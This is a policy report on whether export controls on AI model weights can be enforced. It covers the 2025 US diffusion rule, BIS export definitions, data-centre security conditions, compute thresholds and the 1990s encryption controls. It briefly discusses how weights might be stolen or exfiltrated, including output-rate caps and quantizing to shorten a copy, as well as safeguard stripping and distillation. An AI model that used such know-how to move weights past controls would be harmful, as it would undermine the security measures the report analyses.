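# Can Export Controls on AI Model Weights Be Enforced?

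## Model weights and what enforcement means

Export controls on AI model weights legally restrict sending the numbers a model learns in training abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals at home. Anyone who has those numbers can run the model, so governments worried about hostile uses of AI have tried to control them much as they control sensitive machinery. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the history of American policy. The United States restricted advanced chips from October 2022, and in January 2025 it controlled the weights of the most advanced privately held models for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same underlying law to require the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign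 person. China also imposes export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it could restrict its firms' future models.

Doubts about enforcement predate all of these measures on models. In late 2024, while American officials were drafting the first one, Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that the key question was "how such controls could ever be enforced". Eitel noted that the United States and Europe had banned the sale of many chips to Russia, yet Russia was still using Western chips to aim missiles and drones at Ukrainian civilians. Eitel asked how governments that could not stop hardware would stop bits and bytes. Officials also had yet to decide whether to control open or closed models, and whether to draw the line by computing power or by what a model can do. Those choices would determine what enforcers had to look for.

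### Holding a model and using one

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and the billions of numbers used in them. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts these numbers until the model's output becomes useful. The final numbers are the weights, which developers store as files.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explains why these files matter so much. To use a model without restriction or monitoring, someone who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal, and enough computing power to run it. A copy is worth having because running a model costs far less than training one. The report's 2024 figures put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200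 million, while processing a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, costs less than half a cent.

Most people who use a leading model never have a copy of its weights. They have hosted access, which means they send a request over the internet and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. The provider can log the request, refuse it or close the account, but it can't do any of this when someone runs their own copy of the weights.

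Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights private and sell hosted access. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Chinese models R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen (Alibaba) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) as prominent examples. Publication is, for practical purposes, permanent, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the public can download it.

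### How a US export control works

American controls on civilian goods with possible military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Usually, BIS puts an item on a control list under a classification number, and exporters then need a licence to send it to the destinations that the rules cover (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The 2025 rule did this for model weights under a new number, ECCN 4E091. An unlisted item can still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without public consultation. It did this for chip sales to China, and again with Anthropic in June 2026.

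BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which covers uploads as well as physical shipments. Specialists use the term "intangible transfer" for an export made by network, speech or viewing. The same section also covers deemed exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals.

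"Release" is also a broad term. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, it includes telling a foreign person about the technology or letting them inspect an item in a way that reveals it. Using "access information", such as a password, to cause a release needs the same authorisation as an export would. So a control on weights applies inside the laboratory as well as at the border. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control would barely affect a model's ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but would apply to the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

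Export controls have traditionally not covered hosted access. BIS (2009) advised a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It also advised that the seller therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality, though a separate restriction on knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons still applied. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. Such use involved "no export of software", although it might involve an export of technology. Rozenshtein sees this history as the reason the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, and as a reason to doubt how far the June order could reach.

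Open weights are exempt for a different reason, which is that they are published. In the government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from the EAR unclassified software or technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software or files that let a machine make firearm parts. The government could therefore change its policy of exempting open weights, but that would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

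### The four tasks of enforcement

"Enforcement" covers several jobs, and a government can be good at one and hopeless at another.

Prevention means stopping a forbidden transfer before it happens. Licensing prevents some transfers, since a company that wants to stay within the law will ask first. Access controls, secure data centres and limits on who may copy a file are meant to stop others. Detection means finding out that a transfer took place. Attribution means establishing where a copy came from and who moved it, well enough to convince a court or at least a government. Punishment means penalizing that person or company. The enforcement arm of BIS works with the Justice Department on criminal fines and prison sentences, and with the agency's own lawyers on civil fines and orders revoking export privileges.

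The last three tasks must happen in order, because nobody can punish a transfer they cannot attribute, or attribute one they have not noticed. Prevention can succeed without them, though the prospect of punishment helps. Prevention also matters more for weights than for most goods, because customs officers can seize a smuggled machine, but seizing one copy of a file does nothing about the others. This report uses these four tasks to assess every case that follows, from the encryption software of the 1990s to the American and Chinese measures of 2026.

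### Four claims that the controls cannot work

The oldest objection is that weights are too easily copied. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the 1990s, when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption and the code spread anyway. The usual lesson, they write, is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy and share "at near-zero cost", and open-weight models raise the problem again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects but lose their effect on software that anyone can replicate. Cremean contrasts software, which "cannot be counted and inventoried", with nuclear weapons. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The strongest form of the objection is that a government has to stop every copy, because each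 person who receives one can supply everybody else.

Leaks are also hard to trace. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that transfers of AI models are almost always intangible and so "much less visible" to the authorities. Investigators have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to detect a violation and prove it. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Brockmann wants stronger controls and presents this as a practical difficulty, but a critic can take the argument further. If a copy turns up on a foreign server, the file may not show who took it, when, or how many people have passed it on. The authorities would then detect the leak late and might never identify who was responsible.

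The third claim is that licensing does not stop thieves, because they never apply for a licence. Cremean lists theft among the reasons why even closed models are hard to control, and adds that such controls end up fining American companies and shifting policing onto them. The security literature gives the critics evidence. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", and they argue that developers must reckon with high-priority operations by nation-states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The strongest form of the objection is that the states a control is chiefly meant to keep out are also the ones best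 equipped to steal the weights.

The fourth relies on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. NSPC's *Beyond Export Controls* (2025), a white paper from a national security policy centre at the University of Virginia, calls controls on chips and closed weights vital but argues that competitors are working around them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which it describes as combining distillation with open-source research. The distiller needs only hosted access. No weights leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights has no transfer to prevent or detect. Blocking customers by country may not help much either. A 2026 Atlantic Council analysis mentions reports that Anthropic had cracked down on distillation from China that ran through subsidiaries in Singapore. Whether a model's answers could themselves count as controlled exports is a separate legal question, which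 Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says the debate over chips and weights has obscured.

### Perfect enforcement and useful enforcement

Each of these claims can mean either that a government cannot enforce the control perfectly, so some weights will get out, or that it cannot enforce the control well enough to matter. Critics often conclude the second after proving only the first.

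For emerging technologies, the 2018 Act requires the government to consider how effective a control would be at "limiting the proliferation" of the technology to foreign countries, which is a lower standard than stopping it. The government must also consider the state of development abroad and the control's effect on development at home. Cremean applies this test and still concludes that most controls on AI software would probably be ineffective most of the time, but leaves room for narrow controls on complex, closed systems that nobody abroad can match.

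One confirmed leak proves that enforcement is not perfect, but it is little help in judging enforcement by the weaker standard. That standard is a matter of degree, so applying it requires evidence of how many controlled models stayed where they were, how long a rival had to wait for an equivalent, how much it cost to get one, and whether anyone who broke the rules was caught.

The two sides differ most, I think it fair to say, over how much harm a single failure does.

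A smuggled chip provides only its own computing power, whereas a smuggled set of weights provides the whole model, which the holder can publish for everyone. A control on weights therefore looks much weaker than a control on hardware that fails equally often. However, a thief still needs chips to run the model at scale and may prefer to keep it secret, and newer models will overtake it. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Nevo and colleagues expected the size of frontier models, already terabytes, to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, which it cannot do with its researchers' know-how.

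Even a control that prevented every leak could make no difference if rivals had equally good models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that rivals nearly do. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Usage reflects price as well as ability, so direct tests are better evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe one from July 2026, in which British and American government evaluators compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. While a gap of that size lasts, there is still an advantage for export controls to protect.

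The record is skewed toward public leaks, which make news. Thefts that a foreign intelligence service keeps quiet may never come to light, and transfers that engineers decided not to risk go unrecorded.

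## The 2025 AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the first American control on model weights, so the control adds no leaks or deterred transfers to that record, but it does leave a detailed design. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, set out which weights needed a licence, who could receive them without one, how a foreign data centre had to guard them, and what its operator had to tell the government. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions.

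### Why BIS wanted to control weights

Much of what goes into a model is hard to keep secret. BIS noted that developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and that rivals can reverse-engineer much of the rest. But producing new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. BIS already restricted the chips, so if it also restricted the weights, a hostile government could neither easily train an equivalent model nor obtain a finished one. BIS also worried that anyone holding the weights could more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon.

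BIS justified a strict control on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, which critics treat as proof that a control must fail. It wrote that weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and that after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop them spreading further. It saw some risk of theft even when a vetted company in an allied country held the weights, so it required a licence for exports to all countries, not only to adversaries.

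BIS expected the rule to make it "significantly more difficult" for countries of concern to get the most advanced models, but did not promise that it would stop every leak. BIS also valued delay, because it would give the government time to study each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the weights spread. The rule should be judged by whether it makes access harder and slower, which is the weaker of the two standards of enforcement.

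The rule did not restrict hosted access, so developers could keep selling model outputs to customers around the world. BIS accepted that serving those customers well might require keeping copies of a model in foreign data centres, so it set conditions for these data centres instead of banning them.

### Who needed a licence

The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any foreign country, and a licence was also needed to transfer them from one foreign country to another or between parties within one. BIS would presume against granting a licence unless the recipient and its ultimate parent company were both headquartered in the United States or one of 18 trusted countries and territories. The 18 included Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not India, Israel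 or Poland.

Companies from the listed places could skip the application by using an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. They could hold the weights almost anywhere, as long as the facility met the security conditions. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Because eligibility depended on the ultimate parent company, a Chinese company could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in London.

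BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule. The new licence requirement did not apply to permanent, regular employees of companies from the listed places, so an American laboratory could generally let its foreign engineers work with the weights. This spared laboratories much paperwork and made the control rely on employers to watch their own staff.

BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, to cover weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign developer trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too. They remained so after fine-tuning or quantizing, even if that was done on equipment outside American control. A French laboratory that trained such a model in France would therefore have needed a licence to transfer the weights to an Indian company.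 BIS would have had jurisdiction over that transfer, but the rule included no way to detect it.

A foreign company could also rent chips inside the United States, train a model there and take the weights home. BIS addressed this by adding a 28th "red flag" to the warning signs in its know-your-customer guidance for exporters. A cloud provider that helped to train a controlled model for a customer with headquarters or a parent outside the trusted places was to ask whether the customer intended to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights left the country without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

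Enlisting the providers made sense because a company renting out thousands of chips for months is well placed to know who its customer is. But in its guidance, BIS mainly told providers to ask the customer a question, and a customer planning to break the law would answer no. BIS also encouraged providers to take "additional steps" to find out where the weights were going, but didn't specify those steps.

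### How a host had to guard the weights

The exception depended on three of the rule's paragraphs, which covered the building and its computers, the weights, and the staff. Read literally, the exception applied these paragraphs to every foreign facility, including those in Britain and Japan. A parallel paragraph for data centres that BIS had approved in advance applied them only outside the trusted places.

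The general requirements came from existing federal standards. A data centre had to satisfy NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, at the FedRAMP High level, which federal agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine more controls from the same catalogue. The operator had to give weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, install hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, and have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The core server areas could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion-detection system around its perimeter and could respond to an alarm within 15 minutes.

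The second paragraph covered model weights. The operator had to keep them on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, log how people used the models, and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. For each one, it had to work out the output rate its legitimate purpose required, cap the output at that rate, and monitor it. If the cap would let all the weights leave within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface secured against attempts to extract the model.

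A one-terabyte file takes six months to leave at about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of text a second. A commercial service with many customers could easily exceed that rate, so the stricter requirement would have covered ordinary sales as well as engineers' maintenance connections. A cap turns a copy that might take minutes into one that takes weeks or months, giving the operator a chance to notice. Its weakness is that it has to cover every way out. Someone who first quantized the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time, and an employee with a storage drive would not need the network at all.

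The third paragraph required the operator to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. The operator had to check names against US sanctions lists before granting unescorted access, and deny that access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a programme to detect and manage insider threats.

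BIS gave the routine checking to private firms. Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the data centre met the NIST requirements, and the operator had to make the result available to BIS. The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP office and have previously certified a cloud provider at the High level. But the attestation covered only the NIST requirements, and the rule assigned no outside assessor to check the output caps, the dedicated devices or the staff vetting, so the safeguards designed specifically for weights would have had the least independent scrutiny. Companies could also have used the exception for the first eight months without meeting any of the three paragraphs.

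### Where BIS would have learned of a breach

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to serve central European customers from a data centre in Poland. If a Polish company will hold the weights, the developer must apply for a licence, so BIS learns of the plan in advance and will probably refuse. If an American cloud company holds the weights in its own Polish data centre, the exception applies and nobody has to apply.

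The exception also did not require anyone to tell BIS when weights were exported. It required buyers of large quantities of chips to sign a certification, which the exporter passed to BIS before the first shipment, but it required no such certification for weights. The developer had to keep records of its use of the exception, but BIS would see them only if it asked.

BIS would have monitored the host more closely. To import enough chips to serve a leading model, the host would probably have needed "validated end user" status, which BIS gave to data-centre operators it had vetted in advance. Validated operators had to report their chip holdings twice a year, keep records for five years, notify BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement, and admit its officials for on-site reviews. How often officials visited would have depended on the size of BIS's staff, which the rule did not increase.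 The table assumes that the Polish data centre is validated.

| Breach | Who would see it first | How BIS would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer undercounts its training operations and treats the model as uncontrolled | The developer | From a tip, or by asking for the training records |
| The developer sends a second copy to a Polish company without a licence | The developer and the recipient | From a tip or an investigation |
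| The data centre falls below the NIST standard | The operator, or the assessor at the yearly review | From the operator's notice or the assessor's attestation |
| An interface sends more data than its cap allows | The operator's monitoring system | From the operator's notice or an on-site review |
| An intruder or employee copies the weights | The operator, if its logs reveal it | From the operator's notice, or when the copy turns up elsewhere |

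In every row, BIS must either rely on someone else to report the problem or investigate for itself. The twice-yearly reports would not have helped, because they covered the number of chips, not copies of a file.

The design was better at attribution, because usage logs, dedicated devices and a list of vetted staff would have given investigators a few places to start. It was better still at punishing hosts. BIS could revoke an operator's validated status or deny it licences and further chips, which a data-centre business needs in order to grow. That threat would have given hosts a strong reason to guard the weights well, but also a reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else had noticed.

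### Evasion, visibility and the incentive to publish

When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration did not argue that the rule was unenforceable, and an enforceable rule could have had all of these effects. The doubts about enforcement concern gaps in the rule's design.

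One gap was geographical. BIS noted that Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and it expected the danger to be greater with weights. It responded with a worldwide licence requirement and a test of the ultimate parent company. Both work only if someone identifies the parent, and neither covers a model trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction. Later events support the concern, at least for hardware. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of November 2026, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. This gives defenders of the 2025 design some support, because the administration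 that scrapped it has returned to licences and ownership checks, but the new rule's main measures do not address weights.

The objection about visibility is that a strict rule sends business where the government cannot see it. A foreign developer that feared a refusal could train with a non-American cloud provider, and no American company would be there to notice the red flag. BIS expected the opposite from licensing chips worldwide, which it said would show the government where the chips were and who was using them for what. That is plausible for chips, because buyers had few good alternatives, but the argument is weaker for weights. The exception let trusted companies move weights without telling BIS, and those companies were the most likely to have weights to move.

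The largest gap in the rule was that it did not cover weights a developer had posted online, and BIS stated that none of the data-centre conditions prevented "intentional publication". In principle, a company could escape the licence requirement by giving the model to everyone, including the governments the rule was meant to keep out. Few companies would have had reason to do so, because publishing gives up the income from a model that was expensive to train, and a developer could already sell hosted access abroad without a licence. The incentive would have been stronger for a company that planned to publish eventually or made its money elsewhere. BIS knew it was taking a risk, but judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their dangers "for now". It observed that no known open model had yet reached 10^26 operations and said it would keep watch.

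### Identifying a controlled model

Before anyone can enforce a control, they have to know which files it covers. BIS chose training compute as the measure because it rises with performance and because developers set a compute budget before they begin training. It called the measure "a reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better ones as they appeared.

The rule included a method for counting training operations. For a simple network with N parameters, running the network forward on each token of training data takes about 2N operations, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all in use at every step, reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

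An investigator who finds a model on a foreign server can work out N from the file, but the file does not record D. Without the developer's training records, the investigator can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

Other provisions made the count harder. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained largely on a very large one's output could therefore be controlled. Models built on open weights stayed uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded a quarter of the original training or a set number of operations, whichever was higher. BIS gave that number as 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation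 and 2 × 10^25 in its own explanation.

The threshold could also rise. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model weaker than one anybody could download, so it exempted models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open model using the best published methods. Developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling. Either way, someone had to estimate how many operations were needed for a training run that might never have taken place.

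The exemption was also flawed because it too was measured in operations. BIS recognised that private advances in algorithms let closed developers build more capable models with the same compute. A developer with such methods could build a model better than any open one and still fall below the threshold.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than the rule's original threshold of 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, disclosed this in a post on X in December 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, appeared at almost the same time and reported the company's record on a different measure,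 how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Early in 2025, Anthropic had already told the academic Ethan Mollick, in a correction that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The comparison with the rule is fairly close because McCandlish's figure and ECCN 4E091 both count the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. However, Vladimir Nesov observes in a reply that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest, which a government would most want to control, could still have exceeded the threshold. The provision on generated data could also have covered some of the others if Anthropic trained them heavily on the output of a larger Claude.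 McCandlish's figure doesn't settle this because it is for single training runs.

Even so, a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's models is a serious defect. Better policing would not fix it, because exporting those models would have broken no rule. BIS could have set a lower threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act already applies extra duties to models above 10^25 operations. But BIS had rejected a lower threshold because models below 10^26 were already stored around the world and had foreign equivalents, so controlling them would have been ineffective. As training grows more efficient, any fixed threshold will either miss strong models or restrict ones that are available elsewhere. China's draft controls of October 2026 nevertheless use the same 10^26 figure, while the American order of June 2026 avoided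 the problem by naming the two models it covered.

### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Because the announcement was a press release, it changed little in legal terms. BIS said that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, that a regulation formalising the rescission would follow, and that a replacement would come later. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) therefore says that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission.

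Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the rule remained formally in force for another 18 months, while the officials responsible for it had orders to ignore it. A company that exported controlled weights in that period faced no realistic prospect of a penalty under the rule, although a cautious lawyer might still have hesitated to call the export lawful.

In its new rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS "formally rescinds" the regulations that had implemented the diffusion rule and states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also restored the chip licence requirements that had applied to several groups of countries before 2025. There had been no earlier control on weights, so there was none to restore.

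The rule's history is therefore poor evidence for either side. Nobody had anything to evade, and the rule stopped no model from being exported. The security conditions for hosts were due to apply from January 2026, eight months after the order not to enforce the rule, so BIS never held any data centre to them.

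## Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States enforced export controls on encryption software for decades before largely giving them up in 2000. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American officials feared that good encryption abroad would keep information from their intelligence agencies. The law classed encryption with weapons for most of the Cold War and several years after it. People who doubt that anyone can control model weights often start with this history. Weeraman (2026) made the comparison in *Because We Can*, a month after the June order against Anthropic, arguing that the controls restrained only American sellers and their overseas customers because strong encryption was already available abroad.

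### How the controls worked

Diffie and Landau (2000), two computer scientists who opposed the export licensing system, describe it in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. An exporter needed a separate State Department licence for each product and customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final buyer, which a company selling through resellers often could not do. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on what to control. Officials could refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer would get similar equipment elsewhere.

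In 1992 the agency and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a software company, on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, it would have taken more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, the length in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES).

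### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann (1991) hoped that everyone would encrypt their email routinely, so that nobody would attract suspicion by doing it. Intelligence agencies had reason to fear widespread encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that an eavesdropper has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, and that even weak encryption makes this difficult if enough people use it.

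The evidence on how PGP spread is weaker. Phreak FM (2026), a little-known blog, reports that Zimmermann gave the program to a few friends in June 1991, that they posted it on electronic bulletin boards, and that other boards copied it. It says people in Europe, Asia and South America were running the program within weeks.

A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, in a typeface that a scanner could easily turn back into a file. The government did not challenge the book, so a prosecutor would have had to explain why the same text was a munition on a disk but not on paper. It may also have been difficult to prove that Zimmermann had exported anything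 if friends posted the program and strangers copied it.

Officials did defend the distinction between paper and disk in another case. *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) describes how the State Department classified a diskette of source code from the book *Applied Cryptography* as a "defense article". The district court assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control, and a change in the rules made the case moot before an appeals court decided it.

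Officials easily noticed PGP's release and identified its author. They failed to prevent the release, because nobody asked for a licence, and they failed to punish it. Stolen model weights would present nearly the opposite problem, since the thief would hide both the copy and their own identity. PGP is therefore good evidence about open publication but not about secret leaks.

### The Bernstein case

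Most researchers had ignored the rules, according to Diffie and Landau, but Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged them in court. Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, and the State Department restricted both. The district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code is speech. It ruled for him again in 1997, after the Commerce Department took over the controls. Judge Patel objected that the new rules singled out encryption software. Patel also saw little point in treating electronic publication differently from print, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

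In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) found that the regulations made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion over granting it, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Together these faults made the regulations a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

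The victory had little direct effect on enforcement. The 1997 order against enforcing the rules was on hold during the appeal, according to *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Barnes Richardson. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Diffie and Landau write that the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court to declare the case moot. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says instead that the State Department settled and let Bernstein publish. On either account, the government avoided a binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it sent the case back without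 deciding whether national security justified the licence requirement.

### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The government loosened the rules in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, along with the staff who handled them. It then announced that during 1997 and 1998 companies could export DES products quite freely if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products more generally, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products. In 1999, after a bill to loosen the controls had passed five congressional committees, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself.

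Under the regulations of 14 January 2000, key length no longer mattered much. Companies could export retail products after a single government review, and programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the Commerce Department. Many sales to foreign governments still needed approval, as did products for protecting large communications networks. The government had largely stopped controlling public code and consumer software, but it still controlled big sales in which it could identify both the seller and the buyer.

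The government retreated only partly because the controls were hard to enforce. Diffie and Landau also mention the demands of internet commerce and the military's wish to buy secure commercial products, which companies had little incentive to make if they could not export them.

Open-source software was the biggest problem for enforcers. The old rules were written for identifiable manufacturers selling finished products, but programmers around the world were now writing software together and sharing the source code. If an American group left encryption out of an operating system, foreign programmers could add it. Few people complied with the licensing rules for open-source code, and the government's legal authority to demand compliance was doubtful.

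### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

Defenders of export controls can reply that the encryption rules delayed widespread use of encryption for years, because most people use whatever security comes with the products they buy. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, call the controls "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography, in the United States as well as abroad, and judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

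By their account, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Engineers have to design security into a product from the start. A separate, stronger version for Americans would have cost money and shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore offered weak security to everyone.

Netscape, which made an early web browser, produced one version with 40-bit encryption and another with 128-bit encryption. According to a book published by Packt, Netscape had to make some effort to comply with the rules, but it could not keep the stronger version within the United States because people could freely download the browser. The rules could weaken the browser most foreigners used, but they couldn't prevent a foreigner who wanted the stronger version from getting it.

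The evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption is plausible but incomplete. In 2000, encryption still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications, but Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and a weak market, since a secure system is of little use until nearly everyone has it. They do not measure how much of the shortfall the controls caused. They also argued against the policy partly on the grounds that it damaged security at home, so they had a reason to emphasise that damage. For much of the forty years in which the controls succeeded, governments and their armed forces were almost the only customers for encryption, and the controls faced little pressure.

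This kind of delay would also be less useful for weights. An agency that intercepts communications benefits whenever someone fails to encrypt them, so weak products helped it even while determined people used PGP. A control on weights has to work against a small number of capable and determined governments and companies. However, the encryption rules worked best on companies that stood to lose sales, and that part of the method carries over to developers of closed models, which also have sales to lose.

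### Spyware and printed guns

Companies can sometimes escape export controls by moving operations to another country. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added spyware, or "intrusion software", to their common list of controlled items. Each member still decided how to apply the list. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that some countries never joined the group, others enforced the rules loosely, and spyware companies set up subsidiaries where the restrictions were weakest. When export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, for example, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market.

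The Atlantic Council wants governments to track owners, resellers and key staff, because a list of named companies soon goes out of date. It does not conclude that governments should abandon controls. An AI developer would also find it harder to relocate than a spyware company would, because it would need access to thousands of chips in its new country, and taking existing weights there would itself be an export.

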